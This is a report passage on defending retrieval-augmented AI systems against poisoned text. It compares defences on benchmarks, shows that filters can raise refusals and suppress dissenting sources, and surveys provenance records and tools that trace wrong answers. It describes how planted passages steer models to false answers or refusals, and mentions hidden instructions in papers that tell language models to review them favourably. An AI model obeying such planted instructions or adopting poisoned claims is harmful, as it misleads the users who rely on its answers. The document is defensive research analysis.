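Inventors of a defence usually test it on attacks they had in mind. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested seven defences against 13 attacks on a common benchmark called RAG Security Bench. Seven of the attacks promote a false answer and six try to make the system refuse to answer. The table gives results on Natural Questions for two of the false-answer attacks.

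| Defence | What it does | Success of PoisonedRAG | Success of CorruptRAG | Correct answers under CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 62% | 88% | 4% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question | 62% | 83% | 4% |
| Perplexity filter | Drops odd wording | 60% | 89% | 4% |
| Norm filter | Drops odd embeddings | 61% | 89% | 4% |
| InstructRAG | Has the model explain which passages help | 57% | 62% | 37% |
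| Astute RAG | Combines passages with the model's own knowledge | 58% | 69% | 23% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from each passage separately | 31% | 26% | 46% |
| TrustRAG | Clusters, then checks against the model's own knowledge | 5% | 4% | 70% |

The filters for odd text did almost nothing. TrustRAG kept the success rates of all seven attacks that promote a false answer between 3% and 6%, yet the researchers still call its protection limited. One reason for caution is that 28% to 32% of its answers under those attacks were not correct, though few were the answer the attacker wanted.

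Some defences also increased refusals. One of the attacks meant to cause refusals never succeeded against the undefended system, but the system refused 14% of the questions with RobustRAG and 30% with paraphrasing. The attack probably contributed little to these refusals.

The researchers also tried adding more correct passages to the collection, without any defence. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% after a medium-sized addition and to 3% after a large one, matching TrustRAG's result on the original collection. CorruptRAG remained more effective, with its success rate falling from 88% to 50% and then 20%. People who maintain a small wiki may therefore gain more from writing more pages on an important question than from installing a filter.

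### When almost everything retrieved is false

*ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the defences under heavier poisoning, mixing passages from three different attacks so that they resemble each other less. The tests used Llama 3.1 8B and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. With five false passages added per question and five passages retrieved, the attacks succeeded 88% of the time against an undefended system, 84% against RobustRAG and 21% against TrustRAG. RobustRAG helped little because it relies on a vote among the retrieved passages, nearly all of which were false.

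Their own defence, ShieldRAG, brought the rate down to 14% by searching again. It gets a candidate answer from each passage, runs a new search for each candidate, and excludes the passages that produced the candidates. The new searches can find unpoisoned sources that the original search missed. The model then discards unsupported claims and combines what remains with its own knowledge.

However, ShieldRAG answered 57% of the poisoned questions correctly, only slightly more than the 56% the same model got right without retrieval. On Natural Questions, the defended system did slightly worse than the model alone, at 77% compared with 81%. TrustRAG did worse than no retrieval on all three sets of questions that Wei and colleagues used. Against heavy poisoning, these defences at best roughly restored what the model already knew, so they would not help it answer correctly about a subject it knows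 nothing about, such as a small AI company's safety testing.

### Prevented and introduced failures

An attack success rate measured with a defence in place can conceal failures that the defence itself caused. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, looked for these by running each question four times, with clean or poisoned passages and with or without the defence. They call it a prevented failure if the undefended system gave the attacker's answer to a poisoned question and the defended system did not. An introduced failure is the opposite, where only the defended system gave the attacker's answer. If P is the share of questions with prevented failures and J the share with introduced ones, the net effect is

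N = P − J

On 100 HotpotQA questions with one false passage each, TrustRAG prevented the attacker's answer on 20 questions but introduced it on 20 others, so the total stayed at 60. Counting only the preventions would make it seem that TrustRAG stopped a third of the successful attacks. With so few questions, the true net effect could plausibly be anywhere from 12 percentage points worse to 13 points better.

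The scoring was partly at fault because, as in the original PoisonedRAG tests, it counted every answer that contained the attacker's words as a successful attack. When Dahal and Xiong read the 40 answers whose scores had changed, they confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14, TrustRAG's answer had questioned or rejected the false evidence. TrustRAG tends to write long explanations, which makes such scoring errors more likely.

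Dahal and Xiong then had a language model judge whether each answer endorsed the false claim. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 64 of the 69 answers where it gave a definite verdict, but it was often uncertain. The table shows how many of the 100 poisoned questions had answers that the judge found clearly endorsed the claim.

| Defence | HotpotQA, one false passage | HotpotQA, five | Natural Questions, one | Natural Questions, five |
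|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 77 | 42 | 59 |
| Warning to be careful | 61 | 76 | 55 | 65 |
| RobustRAG (adapted) | 34 | 58 | 20 | 47 |
| TrustRAG (adapted) | 11 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

By this measure, TrustRAG was clearly the best. On Natural Questions with one false passage, RobustRAG had come out slightly ahead under the cruder scoring, with 42 failures to TrustRAG's 46. A buyer comparing two products could choose the wrong one because of how the vendor counted failures.

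TrustRAG may also have avoided false answers partly by being vague. On 200 clean HotpotQA questions, the judge couldn't decide whether 147 of its answers were correct, so we don't know how much it worsens answers for ordinary users. Dahal and Xiong adapted the defences to a common system and ran them mainly on a small model, so the original versions might do better or worse. Still, RAG Security Bench also found that TrustRAG helped a great deal, as did Wei and colleagues. Only Yu and colleagues found little benefit, with attacks succeeding 26.0% of the time under TrustRAG and 27.5% without it. They describe TrustRAG as scoring by consensus, so they may have tested a somewhat different version, and they used an attack designed to withstand filtering.

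The most surprising result in the table is that telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised its endorsement of the false answer from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA with one false passage, and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. The reason is unclear. But when Yu and colleagues told a different model to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious information, its endorsement rate fell from 34% to 24%. Even then, the model sometimes noted a contradiction in its reasoning and endorsed the false claim anyway. The effect of a warning seems to depend on the model and the wording, so adding one may increase endorsement of false answers.

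Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that use retrieval scores, which measure how well each passage matches the question. A false passage written for one question often matches it far better than genuine passages do. On HotpotQA, a detector that measured this gap caught 59 of the 60 cases in which one false passage had led the model to give the attacker's answer. With five false passages it caught none of 96, because all five retrieved passages were then false and matched the question about equally well. On Natural Questions, the same detector caught only 32 of 64 cases with one false passage and 1 of 92 with five.

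Partial filtering may not be enough either. In all 96 of the HotpotQA cases with five false passages, at least one of the five could produce the attacker's answer by itself, so the attack might still have succeeded after a filter removed the other four.

### Why most alarms would be false

These experiments plant poisoned passages for every question they use to measure attacks, whereas nearly all the passages in a real collection are clean. Suppose a collection has a million passages, 100 of them poisoned, and a detector finds 95% of the poisoned ones with a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 95 poisoned passages and 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones, so about 0.94% of the 10,094 flagged passages are poisoned.

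A maintainer who spent two minutes on each alarm would need about 336 hours, more than eight weeks of full-time work, to find those 95 passages. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one unpoisoned passage in 10,500.

The problem remains when the same detector checks only the passages that a search returns. If 10,000 searches return five passages each, and ten of those searches each include one poisoned passage, the detector would catch nine or ten of the poisoned passages and flag about 500 honest ones. Only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. In an experiment where every search returns one poisoned passage and four honest ones, 96% would be correct, so a developer who saw only the experiment would greatly overestimate the share of correct alarms after launch.

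Running a second detector over the flagged passages can help. If it had the same error rates as the first and made unrelated mistakes, both would flag about 90 poisoned passages and 100 honest ones from the collection of a million, which a maintainer could check in a day. But detectors often make related mistakes, because a passage that looks unusual to one may well look unusual to the other.

### The cost to minority views

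Deleting every flagged passage without checking it can do more harm than the amount of lost text suggests. Even if only 1% of the honest text is lost, the detector doesn't choose that 1% at random. Detectors flag unusual passages, and in a source on AI safety these include a lone critic's analysis, a new finding that nobody has repeated yet, and an argument from a tradition that most of the field ignores. Such passages are legitimate, and some will turn out to be right.

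The defences that rely on agreement have the same bias. To produce a long answer, the keyword version of RobustRAG that Xiang and colleagues tested writes a separate answer from each of ten passages and keeps a term only if it appears in at least four of those answers. Suppose a fifth of the passages on compute thresholds argue that training computation is a bad basis for regulation, and the system retrieves ten at random. Four or more of them would make that argument in only about 12% of searches, so in the rest the filter could remove it.

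Yu and colleagues' risk score is highest for a claim that would change the answer and that no other document supports. A whistleblower's account of a skipped safety test could therefore score as high as a planted falsehood. If an agent asked about AGRA retrieved several of the organisation's own reports and one independent study by Timothy Wise, an auditor of this kind could reject the study for lack of support. The defences count passages rather than independent sources, which favours organisations that publish a lot.

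New facts also appear in only a few sources at first. If the Commission raises the AI Act's threshold, the first pages to report the change will contradict hundreds of older ones and what the model learned in training. RobustRAG, TrustRAG and Yu and colleagues' auditor would all tend to favour the old figure until enough pages reported the new one, but a company most needs the new figure during that period.

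These studies can't show how much harm a filter does by removing dissenting passages, because their test questions each had a single correct answer and removing dissent did no harm. For a question like what the current threshold is, strict filtering is reasonable as long as the system checks the official text before it rejects a new figure. When informed people disagree, it would be better to keep the unusual passage and tell the user how many sources share its view. RobustRAG's separate answers could provide that count if the system displayed low counts instead of deleting them.

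Maintainers who filter should keep a list of the passages they remove and let authors challenge the removals. Maintainers can also use the list to check for slant. If the filter removes 1% of the passages in favour of compute thresholds and 5% of those against, it is biasing the source, even if every passage it removed looked suspicious.

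## What provenance records can and cannot prove

A filter judges a passage by its wording, or by how well it agrees with other passages. An AI agent could also look at the record of the passage's provenance. People expect such records to settle four separate questions:

- whether the text changed between the publisher and the reader
- which account wrote it
- which person or organisation stands behind that account
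- whether the text is true

Hashes and digital signatures can show whether a text changed in transit, and edit histories show which account wrote it. None of these records shows who controls the account or whether the text is true, although an edit history can help an investigator who has other evidence.

### Changes on the way to the reader

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single character, such as the 5 in 10^25, gives a different one. If a publisher posts the hash of a document, an agent can recalculate it from its own copy and compare the two. Someone who took over the publisher's site could replace both the document and the posted hash, which is why publishers also use digital signatures. The publisher signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Without the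 secret key, an attacker can't produce a valid signature for altered text.

If the European Commission digitally signed the text of the AI Act, an agent could take a signed copy from any law firm's site and confirm that it matched the official version. This would catch an altered threshold, but it wouldn't prevent the error that turned 10^25 into "1025", because the reader's software introduces that error after the file arrives intact.

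A publisher can sign a snapshot of a whole collection so that nobody can tamper with the download unnoticed. But if the snapshot already contains a false edit, the signature only confirms that the publisher released it. An outdated snapshot can also carry a valid signature, so the agent has to check the date too.

### Accounts and the people behind them

Wikipedia keeps the earlier versions of an article, each with its date and the account that saved it. Each version has a permanent link, which still shows that version after the page changes. If an agent cites the permanent link, its user can see the text the agent read, whereas an ordinary link may lead to a version that somebody has since corrected. The history also preserves deleted text, so an agent that compared versions of AGRA's page could have found the missing "Evaluation" section. But it would have had to search the history, and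 a busy article can have thousands of versions.

Researchers can study these histories in bulk. In a disinformation study that The Signpost described in 2022, researchers found 89 editors whom administrators had later banned, mostly for sockpuppetry. They excluded three bots and mapped which other articles the remaining 86 had edited in common. Because they relied on existing bans, they didn't have to judge who had broken the rules and could automate much of the work. But this method finds only accounts that volunteers have already caught.

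A page's edit history shows which account made each change, but not who is behind the account. In 2020, The Signpost wrote that no investigation confined to the wiki can completely prove who that is, because an editor may impersonate a company to embarrass it. In the Portland case, former employees connected the accounts to the firm. Requiring everyone to edit under their legal name would not have solved this problem, because a client can pay a middleman who edits under his own name.

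When a change is reviewed before publication, the record also names the person who approved it. That approval is evidence that the text is true only if the reviewer checked the facts and was independent of the writer. Croatian Wikipedia's administrators introduced falsehoods themselves, so their approval would have been very weak evidence.

### Credentials that travel with the text

A public history stays on the publisher's site, while agents often read copies. Content credentials are an attempt to keep the record with the file. Under the standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a credential is a signed record of where a file came from and how people have edited it. C2PA (2025) states that credentials do not establish whether the provenance information is true. Software can check only that the record is well formed and free of tampering. The record can also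 have gaps, since someone may edit a file without updating its credential. Another signer can attach a new credential later, and readers then have to decide whether to trust that signer.

Credentials are mostly used in images and video. Plain text is harder because a text file has no separate place to store extra data. In its guidance for version 1.3 of the standard, C2PA listed text among the formats that could not carry an embedded record, so publishers had to store the record elsewhere. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) describes a newer method, which converts each byte of the record into one of 256 invisible characters. These characters are part of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, and they normally adjust the appearance of the character before them. Constable and Hadley raised the method for discussion by Unicode's technical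 committee but made no proposal of their own.

Version 2.4 of the standard defines three methods for text. The *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a software library, describes them as invisible characters for unformatted text, a marked block for structured files such as source code, and a script or link for web pages. The main advantage of the invisible characters is that they survive copying and pasting.

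Credentials stored in invisible characters also fit badly with other defences. Cui and Liu (2026) note in *Needle-in-RAG* that some attacks hide instructions in text that people can't see, so a cautious agent may strip out all invisible characters before it reads a page, which would remove the credential too. Retrieval systems also cut documents into passages. If a signature covers the whole document, nobody can check it against a single passage, so the collection's owner would have to check each document on arrival and store the result with every passage.

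### What the official guidance recommends

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance relies heavily on hashes and signatures. It recommends that organisations sign their original data, and that anyone who later changes it sign the revision. It also recommends a signed, append-only log, in which nobody can secretly rewrite past entries. A wiki's history resembles such a log, but editors normally don't sign their changes cryptographically, so readers have to trust the wiki's operator to keep the history honestly.

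The agencies' advice on web data depends on how the data was collected. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired address and put different content there. The agencies say this could cost about $1,000, and in some cases as little as $60. They recommend that whoever compiles the list publish a hash of each item, and that users discard any download that doesn't match its hash.

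The NSA and its partners advise using snapshots of publicly editable sites, such as Wikipedia, only if a trusted party has verified them. They want the sites to copy pages in random order when making snapshots, or to freeze edits until reviewers have had time to check them. They concede that this depends on reviewers being able to recognise malicious edits.

Text gathered from the open web has no such reviewers, and no verified original from which to calculate a hash. Here the guidance recommends relying on consensus. For example, a developer might trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites. This is reasonable if the attacker has to compromise other people's sites one at a time, but it is poor protection against the Pravda network, which repeats its claims across many sites of its own. It would also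 exclude a true report that only one outlet had published. The guidance adds that organisations unable to check web-crawled data properly should not use it until somebody builds a better system of trust. An agent that answers questions by searching the web would then have to give up most of its sources.

The agencies also suggest that an abrupt change in a system's performance is more likely than a gradual one to indicate an attack. But poisoning aimed at a few questions may not visibly change the answers to others, as in Zou and colleagues' experiment.

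### Tracing a wrong answer to its passage

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a tool for tracing a wrong answer back to the text that caused it. When a user reports a bad answer, RAGForensics retrieves the passages that best match the question, and a language model judges whether each one pushes towards that answer. The tool removes those that do, retrieves replacements, and repeats this until it has a full set of harmless passages. In tests with three attacks on three collections, it classified at least 97.4% of passages correctly.

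The tool can also help distinguish poisoning from ordinary error. After it removes the suspect passages, the operator asks the question again. If the model gives the same wrong answer, the researchers attribute the error to the model itself.

RAGForensics did much worse against attacks that made the system refuse to answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, found that it missed between 54% and 87% of the poisoned passages in four such attacks on two collections. Their own tool, RAGOrigin, doesn't rely on one model's opinion of a passage. It gives each passage a score for how closely it matches the question in the retrieval system, another for how well a language model can predict the question from it, and a third for how likely a model is to give the wrong answer after reading only that passage. It puts these on a common scale and averages them:

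responsibility = (match + relevance + influence) / 3

RAGOrigin then sorts the passages into two groups and treats the higher-scoring group as poisoned. On five collections, its false positive rate was at most 3%, and it missed fewer than 1% of the poisoned passages. After the researchers removed the passages it flagged, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time.

Tracing can tolerate a false positive rate of 3% because it examines only the passages most relevant to one reported answer. If it examined 25 honest passages, it would wrongly flag fewer than one on average, whereas a detector that scanned a million would wrongly flag about 30,000. The method assumes that poisoning caused the error. Sorting passages into two groups always produces a higher-scoring group, even if no passage was poisoned, so someone has to rule out an ordinary mistake first.

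Tracing can be fast if the operator has access to a model's inner workings. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses attention weights, which reflect how much the model draws on each word of its input as it writes. When it was used to trace malicious instructions on HotpotQA, 95% of the texts it flagged were malicious, and it found 95% of the malicious texts. It took about 10 seconds per answer. An earlier method, *TracLLM* (2025), took more than 100 seconds and scored 80% on both measures. Operators who rent a closed model can run *AttnTrace* on an open one instead.

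Wang and colleagues also tried their method on a research paper that contained a hidden instruction telling language models to review it favourably, and the method located the instruction. They cite an investigation by the newspaper Nikkei that found such instructions in papers by researchers from 14 universities. Maintainers of AI safety research collections could use the method too, since they take in papers of the same kind.

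A maintainer who finds a bad passage still has to work out which part of it is wrong. Cui and Liu's tool, RAGCharacter, hides passages one at a time and has the model answer again. Once it finds the passage that matters, it does the same with each sentence in it, and then with shorter and shorter stretches of text. In their example, a system names Sydney as the capital of Australia, and the tool traces the error to part of one false sentence. This suits small edits, because a maintainer could correct an exponent without deleting the accurate paragraph around it.

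Cui and Liu scored the overlap between the text the tool marked and the text that was actually poisoned, with 1 as a perfect score. The average ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions, depending on the attack, and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS-MARCO, a noisier collection of web pages. On MS-MARCO, three of the six models answered 29% to 48% of questions in ways that Cui and Liu couldn't connect to any planted claim, so there was nothing to trace.

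Testing passages by hiding one at a time can also implicate an honest source. Dahal and Xiong built cases in which the model gives the attacker's answer only if it combines a false passage with a true one. Removing either passage eliminates the wrong answer, so the test would flag both.

These methods all depend on someone noticing that an answer is wrong. A user who was told that AGRA's deadline was 2021 would have had little reason to report it. The methods also can't trace an omission, since no passage caused it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tool also can't trace attacks meant to cause random errors instead of one chosen answer.

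### What is in use in 2026

Wikipedia's public histories and permanent links have been in everyday use for years, and some of its language editions review changes before readers see them. Hashes and signatures are routine for software downloads, but having every editor sign every revision is still a recommendation. Credentials for text exist as a specification and early software. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification is dated 5 January (C2PA, 2026), and the package that inserts the marked block into files, *c2pa-structured-text*, is at version 0.1.1. The tracing tools are research prototypes, though the feedback buttons they would depend on are already common in chatbots.

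### Four known cases

The table shows what these tools could have established in four cases described earlier.

| Case | Did the text change in transit? | Which account published it? | Who was behind it? | Was it true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland edits | No, so a hash would have matched | The public history names the accounts | Not in the history; former employees named the firm | Not in the history, though it kept the deleted text |
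| Pravda network | No, the sites served what their operators had published | The site is visible, but often not the author | Not on the sites; French investigators traced the administration to TigerWeb | Fact-checkers had to find out |
| Fake preprints | No, a signature would have been valid | An upload record would show it | The researchers disclosed it | No record would show it; a full reading would |
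| Context Hub test | Yes, in a local copy; in a real attack, probably not | A real submission would come from a named account | Shmueli disclosed it; a real attacker could stay hidden | No record would show it; a search for the package would |

In the first three cases, the misleading text reached readers exactly as its publishers had released it, so it would have passed every check for tampering. The Context Hub test is a partial exception, because Shmueli changed a local copy and a signature from the service would have exposed the change. But he was imitating an attacker whose poisoned document the maintainers accept, and the service would presumably have signed that document.

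The public log recorded every Portland edit as the accounts made it. Reporters later used the log to reconstruct the edits, but it didn't prevent any of them. A public log deters people only if they expect someone to read it and connect the edits to them, and Portland had hired a middleman to avoid that connection.

Knowing where a text came from can help even when its truth is uncertain. An agent that recognised a Pravda site could tell the user what French investigators had found about it, and the user could then judge the site's claims with that in mind. Very few of the pages in ISD's study gave readers this information.

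### What a publisher could offer, and what an agent could record

A publisher of an AI safety or policy source could attach provenance details to every passage its knowledge endpoint returns. Along with the sentence on the compute threshold, for example, an agent would receive the date and permanent link of the revision, the source (Article 51 as consolidated on 27 July 2026), the name or pseudonym of the person who last checked the sentence, and the date of that check. These details have to accompany each passage because the agent may never see the rest of the page.

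The most useful provenance information is the source for each claim, because an agent can use it to check the claim without trusting the publisher. On the Longterm Wiki, listing sources would also show which grades rest on evidence and which were guessed by a model.

Publishers could also keep a public list of corrections, with the false wording, the correct wording, and the revisions that contained the error. Alberto Fittarelli warned through Citizen Lab that once a small edit has spread, "it becomes really hard to claw it back". A company with a stale copy could check the list every night and replace the affected passages. The list should also include large removals, since a notice that somebody had removed the outside evaluations from AGRA's page would have given agents a reason to look for them.

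A public list also means the publisher doesn't have to find everyone who holds a copy. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes watermarks that let a dataset's owner detect when another system is using it. These watermarks are designed to expose unauthorised use, and using them to deliver corrections would be laborious.

For each answer, an agent's software could record the question, the identity and boundaries of each passage, and the exact text the model received. Cui and Liu need all of these for tracing. The software could also record the time, the revision number and any action the agent took. Suppose a company learns that a wiki gave the threshold as 10^26 for three days in March. It could search its log for that revision and find the compliance note stating that the company didn't need to notify the Commission. Without the log, it would have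 to recheck every note from that period.

Logging five passages of 2,000 characters for each of 10,000 lookups takes about 100 megabytes, so storage costs almost nothing. Confidentiality is a bigger concern, because the log shows what the company was worried about. The software that assembles the prompt should write the log, because the model's own citations are less reliable. Wang and colleagues point out that an injected instruction can mislead a model into citing the wrong text.

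### Costs and objections

Most of this work would fall on people who already have too little time. If a wiki has 10,000 factual statements, and finding and recording a source for each takes five minutes, the job would take about 833 hours, or nearly 21 weeks of full-time work. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the official guidance to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, which can generally pay staff to follow it. Volunteers will need something much simpler. A small wiki could start by recording sources for the thresholds, deadlines and legal duties that people are likely to act on.

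Provenance checks also use the publisher's computing power. Petrillo and Müller, in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, report that bots account for 35% of Wikimedia's page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. Agents that fetched an article's full history at every lookup would add to that, so publishers would do better to send the revision details with the passage. Petrillo and Müller already ask companies that reuse Wikimedia's text to link to the source. They also warn that any bot can claim another's identity, so a publisher can't tell from an agent's name who is reading.

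Requiring signed revisions is hardest on editors who need to stay anonymous. Someone who documents a government's surveillance programme, or an employee who describes a skipped safety test, may be in danger if the signature can be traced to their legal name. If editors could sign under pseudonyms, readers could confirm that the same key had signed all of an editor's work and judge the editor by that record without learning their identity. A paid editor could also build a good record this way. But real names didn't expose the middleman's clients either, so requiring real names would make editors much less safe for little gain.

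Signed text may also win more trust than it deserves. In the *DRNOISE* experiment, a professional appearance alone made GPT-5.4 adopt false claims more often. The experiment did not test signatures, but a label such as "verified" could easily have a similar effect on a model or a person. The label should therefore state only what the software checked, for example that the text has not changed since a named publisher released it on a given date. An agent that rejected all unsigned text would also favour organisations with the staff to sign everything.
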